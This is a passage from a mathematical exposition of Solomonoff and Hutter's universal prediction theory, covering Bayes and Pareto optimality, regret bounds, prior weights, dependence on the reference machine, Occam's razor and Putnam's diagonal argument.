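A predictor is Bayes optimal if no other has a smaller value of $L_n(\xi,\Lambda)$. The universal predictor, written $\Lambda_\xi$, makes the guess with the lowest expected loss under $\xi$ at each step. According to Hutter's course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, this greedy rule is optimal if the loss function is known and the guesses do not influence later symbols. It is optimal because $L_n(\xi,\Lambda)$ is a sum over all possible histories, where each term is the history's probability times the expected loss of the guess made there. A guess affects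 only its own term, so minimizing each term separately minimizes the sum.

For the same reason, Bayes optimality does not conflict with learning. The predictor's guesses do not affect the sequence, so they do not affect the weights it gives its candidates. It therefore never has a reason to make a guess that looks worse now in order to learn something. The convergence theorem and the square-root bound on regret apply to the same guesses that are best under the prior.

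### Pareto optimality

Hutter derives Pareto optimality from Bayes optimality by contradiction. Suppose that the loss of some predictor $\Lambda$ is no greater than that of $\Lambda_\xi$ on any source in the class and strictly smaller on one. Since all the weights are positive, $\Lambda$ also has a smaller weighted average loss, which is its expected loss under the mixture. This is impossible because $\Lambda_\xi$ is Bayes optimal, meaning that no predictor has a smaller expected loss under the mixture. The proof covers error counts as a special case and applies to single steps as well as totals.

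The mixture's probabilities are also Pareto optimal if one measures their squared distance from the source's probabilities, or their relative entropy. The mixture's forecast $z$ is the weighted mean of the candidates' forecasts $y_\nu$, and for any rival forecast $r$,

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\left(|y_\nu-r|^2-|y_\nu-z|^2\right)=|r-z|^2.$$

If $r$ differs from $z$, the right-hand side is positive, so $r$ is farther than $z$ from at least one candidate. Any other forecast therefore does worse than the mixture on at least one source.

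Hutter points out that the result fails for absolute distance. For example, suppose three equally weighted candidates assign three symbols the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The mixture then forecasts about (0.5, 0.33, 0.17), and its absolute distances from the candidates are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.33. The forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has distances of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, so it is as close as the mixture to the first two candidates and closer to the third. Hutter does not consider this a serious defect, because the theorem holds for every loss that depends on a decision and an outcome.

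Pareto optimality still permits a rival that is much better on many sources and slightly worse on a few. Hutter therefore adds a *balanced* version, which says that the changes in loss, weighted by the prior, cannot add up to a gain:

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\left[L_n(\nu,\Lambda)-L_n(\nu,\Lambda_\xi)\right]\ge 0.$$

If a rival's loss is $\Delta$ higher than the universal predictor's on a single source $\lambda$, its loss on another source $\eta$ can be at most $\Delta\,w_\lambda/w_\eta$ lower. For example, a rival that makes one extra error on a source of weight $2^{-20}$ can make at most about 0.001 fewer errors on a source of weight $2^{-10}$. If the extra error is instead on the source of weight $2^{-10}$, the formula gives a limit of 1,024 fewer errors on the other source. But if that other source is deterministic, the universal predictor makes at most 20 errors on it, so the rival can make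 at most 20 fewer.

The condition for balanced Pareto optimality is a rearrangement of the condition for Bayes optimality, so it also depends on the weights. Even a mixture with absurd weights is optimal in this sense relative to those weights.

### Almost every predictor is Pareto optimal

Hutter considers Pareto optimality a minimal demand on a predictor. In the universal class, it does not set Bayes mixtures apart, although he writes that it emphasizes their distinctiveness. The following derivation is not in his paper and uses only the fact that probabilities sum to one.

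Suppose that the class contains every computable deterministic sequence, as Solomonoff's does, and that the loss is the *log loss*, $-\log\rho(x)$ for a predictor that gives the string $x$ the probability $\rho(x)$. Let $\rho$ be any probability measure, and let $\rho'$ be a probability measure that does at least as well on every source in the class. For each binary string $x$ of length $n$, the class contains the sequence that starts with $x$ and continues with zeros. Since $\rho'$ does at least as well on that sequence, $\rho'(x)\ge\rho(x)$. This holds for all $2^n$ strings of length $n$, and both sets of probabilities sum to one, so $\rho'(x)=\rho(x)$ for every $x$. The two predictors are therefore the same, and $\rho'$ cannot be strictly better on any source, random or not.

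Every probability measure is therefore Pareto optimal for log loss. This includes the predictor that assigns probability 1 to an endless run of zeros, even though its loss is infinite at the first 1. It is Pareto optimal because only a predictor that also assigns probability 1 to the sequence of zeros can match its loss there.

Pareto optimality is no more selective when predictors are judged by their error counts, because every deterministic rule for guessing is Pareto optimal. For any rival rule, consider a sequence that reaches a history where the two rules first differ and from then on always continues with the symbol the original rule guesses. The original makes no further errors on this sequence, while the rival makes at least one. The same argument applies to any decision problem in which each available choice is the unique best response to some symbol. For example, if sunglasses are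 the best choice in sun and an umbrella is the best choice in rain, even the rule of always wearing sunglasses is Pareto optimal.

The property does exclude some forecasters when the class is small. If the class contains only coins that land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, a forecaster who always gives heads 0.9 has a higher expected log loss than one who always gives 0.75, whichever coin is the source. Enlarging the class removes such comparisons because it adds a source on which the worse forecaster is right. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove the corresponding result for agents. Acting is not the cause, however, since the property also stops excluding anything in pure prediction.

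The unnormalised Solomonoff prior $M$ is the one predictor that fails the log-loss test. Its probabilities for the strings of length $n$ sum to less than one, and normalisation raises every one of them, so $M_{\text{norm}}$ has a lower log loss than $M$ on every sequence. This does not contradict Hutter's theorem, which he proves for proper probabilities. Normalisation does not change which symbol is the most probable, so the guesses stay the same.

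### How close the error bound is to the best possible

The regret bound is more informative because it excludes most predictors, including the one that predicts only zeros. Hutter shows that, for deterministic sources, no predictor can have a much better bound. His proof uses a class of $2^n$ sequences in which every string of length $n$ begins exactly one sequence. For any deterministic predictor, some sequence in the class makes all of its first $n$ guesses wrong. With $2^{20}$ such sequences, every deterministic predictor makes at least 20 errors on one of them. The universal predictor with equal weights never makes more than 20, so its guarantee is the best possible.

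For random sources he uses a class of $2^n$ distributions, one for each binary string $a$ of length $n$. Under the source labeled $a$, the symbol at step $t$ equals $a_t$ with probability $\frac12(1+\varepsilon)$, independently of everything before. The sources are like coins whose favored side someone has chosen anew for each toss. The past therefore carries no information about the next symbol, and with equal weights the mixture gives both symbols a probability of one half at every step. If it breaks all ties in favor of 0 and the source always favors 1, it makes $\frac n2(1+\varepsilon)$ errors in expectation. The informed predictor makes $\frac n2(1-\varepsilon)$. The excess is $n\varepsilon$, the squared distances sum to $S_n=\frac n2\varepsilon^2$, and substitution gives

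$$n\varepsilon=S_n+\sqrt{4E_n^{\mu}S_n+S_n^2},$$

which is the general error bound with equality.

A predictor other than the mixture could do better on this source, so Hutter averages over the whole class. At each step, half of the sources favor 0 and half favor 1, so any predictor's average probability of error is one half. Any predictor therefore makes at least $n/2$ errors on at least one source, an excess of at least $n\varepsilon/2$. This is half of the upper bound, and Hutter does not know whether the factor of two can be removed. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a predictor that always repeats the previous symbol is wrong almost exactly half the time on every source in his class. Its excess is therefore close to the lower value, so this class cannot settle the question.

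In this construction the bound is tight in terms of $S_n$, and nearly tight in terms of the relative entropy $D_n$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, but it is far from tight in terms of the source's weight. Each source has weight $2^{-n}$, so $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, which limits $S_n$, is about $0.69n$, while $S_n$ is only $\frac n2\varepsilon^2$. Hutter addresses this with a second class of just two sources, whose opposite biases fade over time. If the true source has a small weight, the mixture's excess is of the order of $\sqrt{E_n^\mu\ln(1/w_\mu)}$ divided by $\ln n$, which falls short of the upper bound by a slowly growing factor.

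A standard variation on his construction removes that factor by dividing 10,000 tosses into 20 blocks of 500 and keeping the favored side the same within each block. This gives $2^{20}$ equally weighted sources. With $\varepsilon=0.0224$, even a full block of tosses is weak evidence of which side is favored, and averaged over the two possible biases, any predictor picks the wrong side at least a quarter of the time. So every predictor makes at least 56 more errors than the informed predictor on at least one source. The general bound for a source of weight $2^{-20}$ allows about 535. Both numbers grow in proportion to the square root of the product of the number of tosses and the number of blocks, so no predictor can improve on the square root for all classes of a given size.

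Hutter's companion results give a better guarantee when the forecast is a probability and the loss is logarithmic or quadratic. The total excess loss is then at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, with no square root.

### Which weights are best?

Every mixture with positive weights has the properties described so far, so we need the regret bounds to choose between weights. Each bound depends on $\ln(1/w_\nu)$ and improves as $w_\nu$ grows, but the weights cannot all be large because their sum may not exceed one. Hutter argues that $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$ is the best compromise.

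He compares these weights with any others, $v_\nu$, that are lower semicomputable and have a short program. As in the earlier argument about single steps, such weights give each candidate $\nu$ a codeword of about $-\log_2 v_\nu$ bits. Adding the description of $v$ yields a program for $\nu$, so that

$$K(\nu)\le -\log_2 v_\nu+K(v)+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a constant that does not depend on $\nu$ or $v$. If $K(v)$ is small, switching from $v$ to the universal weights raises $\ln(1/w_\nu)$ by at most a small constant on every source.

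Suppose, for instance, that someone numbers the candidates and gives the $k$-th one a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$. Candidate number 1,000,000 then has a weight of about $2^{-40}$, and its penalty under the universal weights is at most 40 bits plus a constant. Candidate number $2^{1000}$ has a weight of about $2^{-2000}$ under this scheme, but a very short program can specify that number, so its penalty under the universal weights is nearly 2,000 bits smaller. The universal weights are never much worse than this scheme and are sometimes far better.

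Hutter reads the result as a justification of Occam's razor, but he admits that it is more of a "bootstrap argument". The restriction to rival weights with short programs is already a preference for simplicity, and the theorem fails without it. If a source takes 10,000 bits to describe, weights that give it one half reduce the error bound for that source from 10,000 bits to one. Hutter's comparison excludes such weights because describing them requires describing the source.

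The theorem also compares upper bounds, not actual losses. Balanced Pareto optimality implies that switching from one set of weights to another cannot reduce the actual losses on some sources without raising them on others.

Weights other than the universal ones also have this guarantee. The Solomonoff prior belongs to its own class, so one can give it a fixed positive weight and every other candidate a weight of zero. The resulting mixture still dominates every candidate up to a constant. More generally, Hutter notes that all positive weights lead to the same universal distribution within a constant factor, though the factor may be unacceptably large. The argument therefore supports a large family of priors rather than a particular one, and it does not address the size of the constants.

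### Competing with experts instead of sources

The guarantees so far assume that the source belongs to the class. *Prediction with expert advice*, a branch of learning theory, makes no assumptions about where the sequence comes from. Given a set of experts, which may be any forecasting rules, the predictor aims to do nearly as well on every sequence as the expert that does best on that sequence.

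In the binary version that Hutter describes, each expert announces a number between 0 and 1 and loses the distance between this number and the next symbol. The learner announces a weighted average and shifts weight away from experts with large losses. For $N$ experts, of whom the best has a total loss of $L^*$, an algorithm by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues has a total loss of at most

$$L^*+2.8\ln N+4\sqrt{L^*\ln N}$$

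on every sequence. (Later work improved the constants.) Hutter's error bound for $N$ equally weighted sources has the same shape, with 2 in place of both 2.8 and 4, and with the expected errors of any other predictor in place of $L^*$. With $N=2^{20}$ and a competitor that makes 3,000 errors, expert advice guarantees at most 855 more, compared with the 436 found earlier for the Bayes mixture.

The guarantee with the smaller number holds only on average, and only if one of the $N$ sources generates the sequence. When one does, the guarantee covers every possible competitor, including the informed predictor. The guarantee from expert advice holds on every sequence but is of little use if all the experts are bad.

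The expert-advice guarantee for error counts does not hold for a Bayes mixture, because its guesses are deterministic. If one expert always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, then on the sequence that contradicts each of the learner's guesses, the learner makes $n$ errors in $n$ steps, while the better expert makes at most $n/2$. The error bound for the Solomonoff prior still holds because the contradicting sequence is not computable. If it were, the universal predictor would make only finitely many errors on it. Expert algorithms avoid the problem by guessing 1 with probability equal to the announced number, so a sequence fixed in advance cannot contradict their guesses every time.

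Under log loss the two approaches coincide. An expert algorithm can multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\text{loss}}$. If the loss is $-\ln\rho(a\mid x)$, this factor is the probability that the expert gave to the symbol, and a Bayes mixture updates its weights in the same way. The earlier bound on total surprise, which follows from dominance, therefore holds for every expert in the pool, without any assumption about the source.

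Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses this bound to separate reliability from optimality. A mixture over all computable measures is reliable, meaning that its forecasts converge to the truth, only if a computable measure generates the sequence, and it is hard to see how one could establish that about nature. Optimality requires only that the competing predictors be computable, which is plausible if they are methods that people could use. He compares this to Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction, which tried to show that induction succeeds if any method does, not that it always succeeds.

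Sterkenburg points out that the mixture need not converge on every sequence on which some member of the pool converges, so the bound on log loss has to be used in place of that stronger claim. A mixture over all computable predictors is also not computable, so the supposedly optimal method is not a possible method if only computable ones count as possible.

### When is a mixture as good as any predictor?

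Ryabko (2009) proves in *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* that if any predictor predicts every source in a class well, then so does a Bayes mixture of countably many members of the class. This holds even for uncountable classes, such as the class of all coins with biases between 0 and 1, where a mixture over a list cannot give positive weight to every member. The mixture predicts each source in the class well, including those to which it gives no weight, whereas many Bayesian guarantees allow exceptions with prior probability zero.

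For example, in the class of all coins, take a mixture over those with rational biases, and suppose that the source has the irrational bias $1/\sqrt2\approx0.7071$. By dominance, the total relative entropy after $n$ tosses is at most $\ln(1/w_q)+n\,d_q$ for every rational bias $q$, where $d_q$ is the relative entropy per toss between the source and the coin with bias $q$. For $q=0.7$, $d_q$ is about 0.00012, and for $q=0.707$ it is about 0.00000003. For any fixed $q$, $\ln(1/w_q)/n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, and $d_q$ can be made as small as one likes by choosing $q$ close enough to the true bias. The average excess per toss therefore tends to zero.

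The total excess need not stay bounded in such a class. In Hutter's formula for mixtures over a continuous range of biases, the excess grows like $\frac12\ln n$ for a single unknown parameter. With a uniform prior and a true bias of 0.7, the excess is about 4.0 after 10,000 tosses and 6.3 after a million. Both values are below the 13.86 allowed for a source of weight $2^{-20}$, though the excess keeps growing without limit.

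A similar construction works for much richer classes. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) describes how to mix over a dense set of parameter values for processes in which the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols, and then over all $k$. The resulting mixture predicts every *stationary* process, meaning one whose statistics do not change over time.

The condition that some predictor works cannot be dropped. No predictor works for the class of all binary sequences, because for any predictor there is a sequence whose next symbol always has a predicted probability of at most one half. Ryabko regards his theorem as a justification of the Bayesian approach to prediction. It gives a good reason to look for predictors among mixtures, but it does not justify the universal weights in particular.

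### Is efficiency the only thing missing?

A universal predictor lacks computational and memory efficiency, and it may also lack worst-case optimality. Statisticians judge predictors by their worst case as well as by expected loss, and Hutter notes that Bayes predictors need not be optimal in the worst case. His slides still come close to treating efficiency as the only standard form of optimality that a universal predictor lacks, since they call Solomonoff's scheme an optimal universal system for inductive reasoning and list its incomputability as a problem. That view is nearly right for expected loss.

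Two coins and two tosses are enough for a counterexample. The coins land heads with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and a predictor's regret on a result is its extra log loss compared with the coin that fits that result better.

| Result of two tosses | Probability under the better-fitting coin | Probability under the equal mixture | Probability under the predictor with the lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
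| heads, heads | 9/16 | 5/16 | 3/8 |
| heads, tails | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/8 |
| tails, heads | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/8 |
| tails, tails | 9/16 | 5/16 | 3/8 |

The mixture's regret is 0.85 bits on two heads or two tails and zero otherwise. The predictor in the last column has a regret of 0.58 bits on every result. No predictor can have a lower worst-case regret, because it would have to give every result a higher probability, and the probabilities must sum to one. Changing the mixture's weights does not lower its worst-case regret, because reducing the regret on two heads raises it on two tails, and vice versa.

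The mixture does better in expectation. Its expected excess is 0.33 bits whichever coin is the source, while the other predictor's is 0.39. The mixture also has the lowest possible worst-case expected excess. Because its expected excess is the same for both coins, a predictor with a lower worst case would do better on both and so have a lower average, which the mixture's Bayes optimality rules out. No predictor minimizes both worst-case regret over results and worst-case expected excess over sources, so two standard kinds of optimality conflict here in pure prediction, even with unlimited computation.

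In the universal class the conflict is less troubling. For every string of length $n$, some candidate predicts it with certainty, so a predictor's regret on that string is its entire log loss. Every predictor assigns at least one such string probability at most $2^{-n}$, so its worst-case regret is at least $n$ bits. Only the predictor that always gives each symbol probability one half attains this minimum, and it never learns. The Solomonoff prior dominates that predictor, so its worst-case regret exceeds the minimum by at most a constant, the number of bits needed to describe a fair coin.

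The claim about efficiency therefore holds only for expected loss and only up to additive constants. Even then, it does not account for the failure to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequences. The lack of computational efficiency is a far more serious gap, because the Solomonoff prior is incomputable.

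## How far do the guarantees depend on the reference machine and on a computable source?

Every bound for the Solomonoff prior contains $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest program for the source. Changing the reference machine changes this length by at most a constant, which stops mattering in the long run but can exceed the number of observations anyone will ever make. The bounds also assume that the source belongs to the candidate class. They still hold if some candidate stays close enough to the source, and otherwise the predictor can still learn some partial patterns.

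### The invariance theorem

A universal machine $U$ in Solomonoff's sense can run any program for another machine $V$ if the program is preceded by a fixed string $v$ that acts as an interpreter. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) contrasts this with Kolmogorov's weaker requirement that no other machine give descriptions shorter by more than a constant.

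Putting $v$ in front of a program for $V$ turns it into a program for $U$, so programs grow by at most the length of $v$. If $V$ is universal too, the same holds in the other direction. For every candidate $\nu$, therefore,

$$|K_U(\nu)-K_V(\nu)| \le c_{U,V}.$$

This is the *invariance theorem*. The constant depends on the two machines but not on the candidate or the data.

For a predictor with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, changing the reference machine adds at most $c\ln 2$ to $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Suppose $c$ is 100 and the source had a weight of $2^{-20}$ on the old machine. If the source is deterministic, the bound on the number of errors can rise from 20 to 120. For a coin that shows heads with probability 0.7, the general bound on extra errors in 10,000 tosses can rise from 422 to 1,086, and the direct count from 69 to 416. The direct count holds for any number of tosses, so the new machine adds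 at most 347 to it even in ten million tosses, where the informed predictor makes about three million errors.

Two universal predictors come to agree on almost every sequence that a computable source produces, because both converge to the source. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff priors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other.

### What the constant can hide

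Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how large the constant can be. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no short program for a string of a million random bits and gives it a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine could print this string on the input 0 and, on any input that starts with 1, run the ordinary machine on the rest. It would also be universal, but it would give the string a probability above one half.

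Basing a predictor on this second machine would do little harm. The machine runs every ordinary program with one extra bit, so the predictor's error bounds are almost the same, and the odd hypothesis loses its weight as soon as the data depart from the string. A machine does more harm if it needs many extra bits to run ordinary programs.

With a badly chosen universal machine, a predictor can be wrong about 970,000 times in a row on a sequence of only zeros, one of the simplest sequences there are. One such machine reads a million bits before it prints anything. If they are all zeros, it runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of its input. Otherwise it uses the rest to simulate a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.51. Its prior is therefore almost entirely the coin, with a share of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ for the ordinary prior. The predictor guesses 1 every time until the coin's probability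 for the data, $0.49^n$ after $n$ zeros, has fallen to roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, under which the predictor can make a million more errors than the ordinary one.

For any computable forecaster that never gives a symbol probability zero, and for any finite amount of data, some universal predictor makes nearly the same forecasts throughout that data.

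Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, attributes the disagreement over the invariance theorem to whether the machines or the sequence are chosen first. If two people fix their machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the difference between their description lengths becomes insignificant relative to the lengths themselves. If they fix the sequence first, one of them can still choose a machine that makes the difference as large as desired. The theorem therefore supports claims about growth, such as that the complexity of a sequence increases like the logarithm of its length, but it doesn't give meaning to the complexity of a single short string. A forecaster with a fixed data set is in the second situation. If the shortest interpreter between two machines is 10,000 bits long, the theorem gives no useful comparison of the two predictors on the first 10,000 binary symbols.

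The usual answer to incomputability is to use computable approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2023) argues that this is in tension with the long-run answer, because different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate but their computable approximations do not always converge.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates how a change of reference machine weakens the guarantee for a learned predictor. The predictor is trained to within a relative entropy of $\eta$ of one machine's mixture and then tested on sources drawn with another machine's weights. This adds a term of order $c+4^{c}\eta$ to the guarantee. One factor of $2^c$ comes from the program lengths, and another from rescaling the weights to sum to one. The training error is therefore multiplied by about a million when $c=10$, and by about $10^{60}$ when $c=100$. The guarantee keeps its form,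 as the paper claims, but it gives little information unless the machines are very similar or the imitation is almost perfect.

### The search for a natural machine

Most people would call Müller's first machine more natural than his second. He tried to express this judgment mathematically. The second machine needs one bit to emulate the first, but the first needs about a million bits to emulate the second, so perhaps machines are unnatural if they are hard to emulate.

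To measure this, Müller defines a random walk on the universal machines. After reading one bit of input, a machine behaves like another machine that takes the remaining input. The walk starts at some universal machine, feeds it a bit, moves to the resulting machine, and repeats. If both bits lead to universal machines, the walk chooses between them with a fair coin flip. If the walk had a *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities that further steps leave unchanged, those probabilities could serve as weights in an average over all machines, and unnatural machines would have very little weight.

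No such distribution exists. Müller constructs an infinite series of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ in which $M_i$ starts by reading $i$ bits. If all of them are zero, it turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, with probability $1-2^{-i}$, it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least that chance of never returning. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

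His second proof gives a more general reason. Applying any computable renaming of output strings, such as exchanging zeros and ones, to the output of every universal machine leaves the set of machines unchanged. A stationary distribution would therefore have to give a string the same probability as every string it can be renamed to. Each string can be renamed to infinitely many others, so every string would have probability zero.

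Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, such as a set in which a certain input word always resets the machine to a fixed universal one. But renaming the outputs turns such a set into another that could equally well be called the natural one. Müller concludes that this ambiguity will defeat every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine. His argument is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that every possible criterion fails. A criterion could prefer renamings that have short programs, for example, but determining which programs are short would require a reference machine.

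Recent work mostly tries to accommodate the ambiguity in the choice of reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the universal machines and averages over them. This yields exactly the same class of priors as choosing a single machine, because a weighted average of universal mixtures is again a universal mixture. The choice of machine therefore becomes a choice of weights. The paper uses this result to give a partial answer to Hutter's 2009 question about natural Turing machines. It argues that a class of machines that is especially good for induction could not allow arbitrary weights on its members.

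*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a convention in which everyone agrees on one simple machine. People can still write programs in their preferred languages, but their interpreters count as part of the information they bring. The specific choice of machine then matters little. This is a sensible way to account for the interpreters, and the paper's bounds explicitly include the influence of that personal information. But the convention doesn't specify which information people should bring, and two people with very different interpreters can still make very different forecasts from the same short record.

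*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a stricter theory, in which a claim is a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. One such prediction is that the probability of another one approaches certainty as a run of ones grows longer. But the theory makes no prediction about what follows exactly ten ones, because some universal machines make another one likely and others make it unlikely.

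All these results concern pure prediction. For a learner that acts, the choice of machine can do permanent damage.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Supporters of the theory often present it as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg reconstructs their argument in two steps. First, Solomonoff's predictors are biased toward simplicity, since they give more probability to continuations that make the data more compressible. Second, these predictors are reliable, since they converge to the truth in essentially every case. It seems to follow that preferring simplicity leads to the truth.

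Sterkenburg then restates both steps using the equivalence between random programs and Bayes mixtures. In the first step, the predictors with a preference for simplicity are exactly the mixtures over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, so they assume an effective source, meaning one in that class. In the second step, "essentially every case" means every case in which the source is effective. The conclusion becomes that predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. Similarly, any Bayes mixture is reliable if the source belongs to the class it mixes over.

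If we exchange the weights of two deterministic hypotheses, one with a 10-bit program and one with a million-bit program, the predictor still converges to whichever one is the source. The exchange only raises the bound on errors for the simple hypothesis from 10 to a million and lowers the bound for the complex one from a million to 10. Convergence thus requires positive weights, and favoring simplicity affects only which sources the predictor learns quickly.

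One reply on Hutter's side is that his theorems bound the number of errors as well as proving convergence, and his comparison of those bounds favors weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Sterkenburg answers that this does not single out a prior, because every Solomonoff prior can be written as a mixture whose weights are universal in Hutter's sense. He adds that even if someone found a privileged set of machines, the argument for Occam's razor would need a new theorem showing that predictors based on those machines are more reliable than the others.

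The other part of the reply is that the assumption about the source is very weak. Hutter writes that all valid physical theories are computable to arbitrary precision, in a probabilistic sense, so the class contains every environment one could reasonably expect. This is a strong answer to the charge that the theory assumes a simple world, since the class contains sources of any finite complexity. Computability is still an assumption about the world, however, and Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knew, does not share statisticians' computational limits.

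Little remains of Occam's razor beyond the fact that no weighting can favor more than a few of infinitely many hypotheses, so some bias is unavoidable. If the weights have a short program, the bias favors hypotheses that are short in a language built from those weights. But Sterkenburg points out that any predictor prefers simplicity under some measure of description length, so a preference for simplicity cannot explain why some predictors succeed and others fail. Once someone has chosen a language, the theory describes precisely the benefits and drawbacks of preferring simplicity, but it gives no reason to expect the world to be simple in that language.

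### Sources outside the class

Dominance does not apply directly to a source outside the class, but Hutter discusses two cases in which the bounds still hold.

In the first case, the source is itself a mixture of finitely many candidates. Suppose someone chooses between two candidate sources with odds that no program can compute, and the chosen one then generates the whole sequence. The resulting distribution may be outside the class, but the predictor's mixture still gives every string at least its probability under that distribution times the smaller of the two candidates' weights.

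In the second case, the class contains a candidate $\hat\mu$ that is close to the source $\mu$. The logarithm of $\mu/\xi$ is the sum of the logarithms of $\hat\mu/\xi$ and $\mu/\hat\mu$. Dominance limits the first of these on every string, so its average is limited whatever the source is, and therefore

$$D_n \le \ln\frac{1}{w_{\hat\mu}} + D_n(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu),$$

where the last term is the total relative entropy between the source and the nearby candidate over $n$ steps. If that term never exceeds a constant $c$, all the earlier bounds hold, with $w_{\hat\mu}e^{-c}$ in place of the source's weight.

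Bounded divergence is a demanding condition. For example, given an incomputable sequence $a_1a_2a_3\dots$ of zeros and ones, a source could produce $a_t$ at step $t$ with probability $\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{t+1}\right)$. This source approaches a fair coin, and its total divergence from a fair coin over the infinite sequence is only about 0.33. The bound on the universal predictor's total error rises by that amount, and the predictor still converges. If the source instead produces $a_t$ with probability 0.55 at every step, its divergence from the fair coin grows by 0.005 per step and reaches 50 after 10,000 steps, so the bound no longer implies convergence.

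This failure can be real, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose someone chose the favored symbols in advance by tossing a fair coin. Averaged over those choices, any predictor without access to them is wrong half the time, while the informed predictor is wrong 45% of the time. The difference is 500 errors in 10,000 steps and keeps growing. The worst case is the incomputable sequence whose every symbol differs from the universal predictor's guess.

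Hutter's point about physical theories therefore needs some care, since being computable to arbitrary precision does not guarantee a bounded divergence, as a coin with an incomputable bias shows. As in the earlier example of an irrational bias, the average excess per toss still goes to zero, but the total excess no longer has a constant bound. The earlier bound on log loss relative to each candidate holds for every source.

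### Learning part of a pattern

Sometimes only part of a sequence has a pattern. Suppose every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and incomputable. Such a sequence might begin 00 11 11 00 11. A child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits, and a universal predictor ought to learn to predict them too.

Classification has the same structure, as when a program sees an image of a letter, guesses the letter, and is then told the correct one. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable distribution describes how the images arise. Hutter raised the question in 2004 and listed it as open in 2009. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) found that the answer depends on normalisation.

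If the odd bits come from a fair coin, the convergence theorem already covers the case, because a coin followed by a copying rule is a computable source. The case is harder when the odd bits don't come from any computable source. If the class contained a candidate that made $M$'s own forecasts for the odd bits and predicted the copies with certainty, dominance would bound $M$'s total loss on the even bits. But $M$'s forecasts are ratios that no program can approximate from below, so the class need not contain this candidate.

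Lattimore and colleagues consider the programs that print the sequence correctly up to some even place and then print the wrong bit. Since the copying rule is computable, a machine can check such a program's output and stop it at the first violation. The mistake thus marks the end of the string, so the program describes exactly one finite string. The combined probability of these programs is at most a constant times $2^{-K(y)}$, where $y$ is the string with the wrong last bit. Changing the last bit changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, so the same bound holds with the correct string $x$ in place of $y$.

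The last step uses a theorem by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky that the ratio of $2^{-K(x)}$ to $M(x)$ tends to zero along every infinite sequence. The normalised forecast for the wrong bit is at most a constant times this ratio, so it tends to zero and the forecast for the correct bit tends to one. The result holds for every reference machine and for any computable rule that sometimes predicts the next bit and is always right when it does.

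Without normalisation, the forecast for the correct bit can fail to approach one. Lattimore and colleagues show this by constructing strings after which $M$ gives most of its probability to the output stopping. For a given $n$, they extend a string one bit at a time. Whenever appending one bit would give a string with probability above $2^{-n}$, they append the other bit. Each step removes at least $2^{-n}$ of the remaining probability, so the process ends with a string $z$ whose two continuations have a total probability of at most $2^{1-n}$. A program can compute $z$ from $n$, print it and then print nothing more, so $M(z)$ is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, which is far larger than $2^{1-n}$ when $n$ is large. Joining such strings and doubling every bit gives a sequence that obeys the copying rule. At infinitely many even places in this sequence, $M$ gives at least a fixed share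 of its probability to the output stopping.

In the long run, normalising makes no difference to someone who only needs to guess the next bit. The unnormalised forecast for the wrong bit also tends to zero, while the forecast for the correct bit stays above a positive constant, so both versions eventually guess every copied bit correctly. The failure affects the stated probabilities, so it would matter to someone who used them to set betting odds. Normalising makes the forecasts no harder to compute, because a program can only approximate either version.

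Unlike the theorems for computable sources, the theorem on selected bits gives no error bound. It implies that the errors on the even bits eventually stop, but not how many there will be or when the last one will occur. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that the total shortfall from certainty might be at most a constant times the complexity of the rule, but leave this open. They also leave open whether the result extends to rules that only give probabilities for the selected bits, and to rules whose programs may run forever instead of abstaining.

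## Why can no universal predictor be cheap in time and memory?

No program can learn to predict every computable sequence, however much time and memory it uses. For any predictor program, a second program can run it and always output the symbol to which it assigns the lower probability. This produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. The Solomonoff prior does learn every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. Counting the steps and memory that the second program uses also shows how much time and memory a predictor needs to learn more limited classes of sequences.

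### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963 as an objection to the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. Slightly simplified, Putnam required that any adequate definition meet two conditions. On every computable sequence, the probability of the symbol that actually comes next must eventually rise above one half and stay there, and the probabilities must be computable. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) asks whether Solomonoff's predictor escapes the objection.

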